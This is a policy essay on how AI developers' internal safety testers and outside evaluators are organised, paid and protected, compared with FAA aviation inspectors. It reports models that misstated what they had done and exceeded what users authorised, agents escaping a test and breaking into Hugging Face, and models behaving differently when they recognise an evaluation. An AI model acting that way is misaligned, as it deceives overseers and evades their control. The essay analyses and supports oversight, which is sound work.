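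Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the model's scores with levels it set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove one. The company therefore also considers other evidence, such as the results of experts' attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. Whether a model has reached a tier is "a holistic judgment" of all this evidence. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, and the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

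Testers must rely heavily on their own judgement, which is where Davis would expect a conflict of interest to do most harm. The results also depend on how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt as a lower bound, because better methods may later reveal more. A tester who stops early can therefore produce a reassuring score without writing anything false.

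Developers publish safety test results in reports on new models, often called system cards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers that have signed the code of practice under the EU AI Act send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models.

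In aviation terms, all of these documents are part of the applicant's showing of compliance, and nobody then makes a finding. The closest parallel to an internal tester is Europe's compliance verification engineer, who signs only for the company, but there EASA makes the official decision.

Readers often get too little detail to judge the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, including how the developer ran each test and how the result affected its decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with that standard. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's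 on Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Newer reports may be more detailed. A badly described test may still be a good one, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is from the report.

Practice also varies widely among developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and Anthropic first overall, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Most of the evidence below comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it probably reflects some of the better internal testing.

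### The tester's position and the unit member's

| | Unit member | Internal safety tester |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The company, with the FAA's approval | The company |
| Who pays and promotes? | The company | The company, often partly in shares |
| Who supervises? | The company, under FAA oversight | The company |
| Who can dismiss? | The company from the job, the FAA from the unit | The company |
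| Whom may they tell? | FAA staff, at any time | Managers; in California, also the attorney general and federal authorities about certain dangers or breaches |
| Who repeats their tests? | The FAA reviews a sample of the work | Nobody has to; outside evaluators may do so by agreement |
| What is the result? | An official finding | Evidence for the company's own decision |

A unit member who refuses to sign can hold up an approval, at least until a colleague signs instead. An AI release doesn't require an internal safety tester's signature, so a tester who finds a bad result can only report it and hope that whoever decides on the release takes it seriously.

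An AI developer can also replace the people in charge of testing without outside approval. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led its team on catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The company said he would still work on safety, and the move may have had a good reason. But no public body had a say in it, whereas the FAA would have a say in replacing a unit member.

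When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its directors to consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity in decisions on safety and security. An aircraft manufacturer's directors have no such duty. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the requirement the most important concession the officials obtained. It would help a tester whose warning reached the board, but managers decide much of what the board hears.

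Shares may be the largest difference in incentives. AI developers commonly pay staff partly in equity, and their value has risen enormously. Suppose a tester owns $2 million in shares and a bad result would delay a release and lower the company's value by 1%. The tester would lose $20,000, while an aircraft engineer with $100,000 in shares would lose $1,000 from the same fall. (All these figures are invented.)

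Owning shares can also give a tester a reason to speak up. If an unreported fault had a 5% chance of halving the company's value, silence would cost the tester an expected $50,000, more than the delay would. But if the harm fell mostly on other people and the company would lose only a tenth of its value, silence would cost the tester an expected $10,000. Shares therefore make a tester care about disasters that would ruin the company, but much less about those it would survive.

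Equity can also give an employer a hold over former employees. Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees* describes the criticism OpenAI faced in 2024 for reportedly making departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that one former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity to be free to criticise the company.

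### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October 2026, is the best public evidence that internal testing can stop a release. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when its release was imminent because of its own staff's test results, though no law required it to. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, but in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also exceeded what the user had authorised (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It could carry on without asking permission, sometimes using external tools when that might be unsafe (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1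 Astra launch*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety involves a trade-off, since a model that always stops at an obstacle is less useful.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence about other kinds of danger. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions will annoy paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for the decision. Chemical companies that policed themselves seem to have been better at preventing accidents than pollution, which mostly harms others. A developer may likewise be less strict about an ability that helps a criminal attack strangers.

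OpenAI's caution in September may not be typical, because the company was under intense public scrutiny at the time. In July, its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

One cancelled release also does not show how often testers' objections prevail, because the public rarely hears of objections that managers overrule. Developers could report how many times each year their testers advised against a release or asked for a delay, and what happened next. If a developer had no such cases in several years, either its models were very safe or its testers were reluctant to object.

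### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that examined the attack with the company's permission. He said OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were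 thinking.

Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denied. The three dismissed researchers wrote to the company's safety committees that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They added that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

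OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

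Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Both accounts could be partly true. An employer might sincerely see a breach of confidence in what a researcher saw as a normal part of working with METR. A company is not allowed to forbid its unit members to contact FAA staff, but no comparable rule sets out what a safety researcher may tell an outside evaluator.

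The dispute can discourage other testers even if OpenAI was right, because colleagues know only that two people whose work involved outside groups lost their jobs. The company could reduce this effect by giving its reasons and evidence to an independent lawyer, with the researchers' consent, and letting the lawyer publish a conclusion.

### Legal protection for testers

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most of those who test models for dangerous abilities. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports.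 If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. These terms meet part of a 2024 request by 13 current and former employees of AI companies, who wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

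SB 53's protection is narrow. The law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so a tester who thinks a model will harm people one at a time may not be protected. The law also protects only disclosures to certain recipients. It would probably not cover what an employee tells METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. It might cover Korbak's warnings to his managers, if a court agreed that the loss of monitoring was a specific danger and not a general worry.

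The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers who report to their employer or to the authorities and, under stricter conditions, those who go public. It forbids reprisals such as withholding a promotion, and if a worker shows that they were harmed after making a report, the employer has to justify the treatment. But many testers work in California and would probably find it hard to use European law against an American employer.

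Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report dangers from AI even when no law has been broken, and let them complain to the Department of Labor and then sue. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

No American law gives testers anything like the FAA's ban on interference, which applies before anyone has blown the whistle. Whistleblower laws prohibit retaliation, so they do not apply when a manager gives a tester three days for work that needs three weeks.

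### Evaluators who work inside the developer

An embedded evaluator is a member of an outside organisation who works inside a developer, with access to its models, records and staff. In principle, the evaluator has a unit member's inside knowledge but works for a separate employer, as a notified body's assessor does.

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies spoke of giving evaluators the kind of access employees have. Later that month, AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

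Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work itself, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture has more at stake than its evaluation fee, but its ties do not prove that it will be lenient. Studies of financial auditors found little sign that consulting fees usually change an auditor's opinion.

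Non-profit evaluators can cover their own costs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they evaluate, and announces that a METR team has begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

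Evaluators who pay their own costs are still not fully independent, because they need the developer to give them access. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They told Reuters that nothing important to their conclusions was lost except what OpenAI redacted. But they also said that fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

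This admission is unusually candid. The evaluators depended on OpenAI for access, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on factories for fees. They may have been right to protect future investigations, but readers cannot tell how much this softened the report.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". According to Reuters' unnamed sources, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position.

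Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access "know that it comes at a cost".

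Anthropic's published terms place evaluators in three tiers. The lowest tier does narrow investigations and needs approval to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators may challenge publicly. The highest tier, which METR occupies, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, started in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider promoting it after SecureBio reviews one chapter of the company's risk report.

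It is reasonable to give a new partner less access at first. But if the developer decides when evaluators move up, those in the lowest tier have a reason to be agreeable while they need approval to publish.

METR's experience suggests that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings. In November, while Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he also conceded that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers to accelerate.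 That danger is real, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR much as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
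|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that uses rewards | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
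| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's task comes closest to checking the internal testers. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring. This could reveal gaps in the tests, but reviewing tests is different from repeating a random sample of them to see whether staff reported the results accurately.

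Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the newsletter thezvi. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. The right is valuable because readers can at least see where information is missing and be suspicious there.

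Critics replied that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI also approves the individual assessors in many cases. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

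Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has a fair point that a four-month pilot cannot begin with access to everything. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because a tester who worries that a manager has hidden a result is unlikely to raise it in a conversation that the company must know about beforehand. A unit member with the same worry could go straight to the FAA.

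### Audits and inspectors required by law

The arrangements described so far depend on the developers' consent. Illinois has gone furthest towards changing that with SB 315, enacted in July 2026, which requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit of their catastrophic risk assessments from 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September, lets organisations earn official recognition as verifiers of AI systems if they show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require any developer to use one. A companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe these laws and argue that developers still largely control what is assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what becomes public.

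A mandate changes the evaluator's position because the developer can no longer refuse all audits. But if the developer can still choose among auditors, as medical-device makers could among notified bodies, it may prefer a lenient one. An Illinois audit will therefore be more useful if the state also controls who may conduct it and publishes the results of inspecting the auditors.

Two proposals in Congress, neither of which is law, would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

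Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for pay, promotion or permission to enter. But the government may struggle to hire people who could earn far more at a developer, and evaluators who hope for such a job later may not want to offend one. Public employment does not guarantee that evaluators can speak freely either, as the experience of junior FAA engineers suggests, and a new government can weaken an inspection body, as happened to the PCAOB. Still, a government evaluator could make a developer's own testers more effective by giving them someone nearby to tell about problems.

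### Remedies that could start now

Back-checks should work better on AI models than on aircraft, because a model is a set of files. If the developer keeps the exact version it tested, an outsider can rerun the same test months later. This lasting evidence meets Strulovici's condition for rewards to keep investigators honest.

If a developer reports 200 test results for a new model and has misreported four of them, an outsider who reruns a random 40 has about a 59% chance of including at least one of the four. If 20 results were wrong, the chance would be about 99%. Testers who knew this would have good reason to report accurately, and they could cite the risk of detection to a manager who wanted a more flattering number.

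Rerunning a test cannot show that the developer chose an easy test or that its staff made little effort to draw out the model's abilities. To detect either problem, an independent team would need the same tools and time as the developer, and its own choice of methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recognises assessments in which outsiders use different methods from the developer's. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the questions it shares. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have learned them in training.

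In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects how it behaves, a problem aircraft inspectors don't face. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the developer's testers and the outside back-checkers may both pass it, and their agreement would prove little. Records of how the model behaved in ordinary use inside the company would be better evidence, but only people with inside access can see them.

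Pooled payment could also begin without a technical standard. Large developers could pay a compulsory fee, as listed companies do for the PCAOB, into a fund that pays the evaluators. But METR's and Redwood's admission shows that money is only part of the problem. The fund would also have to assign evaluators to developers, as Gujarat's regulator assigns auditors to factories, and a law would have to guarantee the evaluators access. Random assignment may not be practical yet because there are few qualified organisations.

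A developer could immediately separate its testers from product managers. The head of testing could report to independent directors, who would also set that person's pay and approve any dismissal, much as the internal auditing profession recommends for heads of internal audit. Researchers who design a safeguard should not decide whether it works. This would be somewhat inconvenient, since they often know best how it might fail, but they could still advise the testers.

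Testers could have a protected line to a regulator even without a standard for safe models. California or the European AI Office could assign each tester a named official who understands the tests, much as the FAA assigns advisers to some unit members. The law would have to protect testers who report ordinary doubts as well as those who report evidence of catastrophe, because a tester often has only doubts while there is still time to act.

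### Remedies that need standards

A unit member checks a bracket against loads that the airworthiness rules prescribe. AI safety testers have no comparable rules for how much help a model may give someone planning a biological attack, how long they must try to extract that help, or what score counts as a failure. Without such rules, an official finding that a model is safe would mean little, whoever signed it. A ban on pressing testers to approve a model would also be hard to enforce, because a manager could always claim to be arguing about what the test should measure.

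Part of the missing standard is a measure of how far to trust an audit's conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods to do so do not exist yet. The scale does not define how much danger is acceptable.

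Brundage and colleagues also want an official body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. Kalkar and colleagues add that a result should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, which is how a unit member's signature works. This rule is harder to follow for AI models, because a developer may update a model within weeks, while an aircraft design may stay the same for years. Each update could make the last result out of date.

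Governments could adopt Braithwaite's most useful idea before complete standards exist. SB 53 already makes each large developer write its own safety rules and follow them, although the state does not approve those rules, as Braithwaite proposed it should. A short amendment could require the head of testing to tell the state whenever the company releases a model that its testers concluded had crossed one of the company's own limits. The company could still release the model, and its managers might be right to do so. But a developer could set its limits so high that no model ever crossed them, so the state would also need the power to send the rules back for revision.
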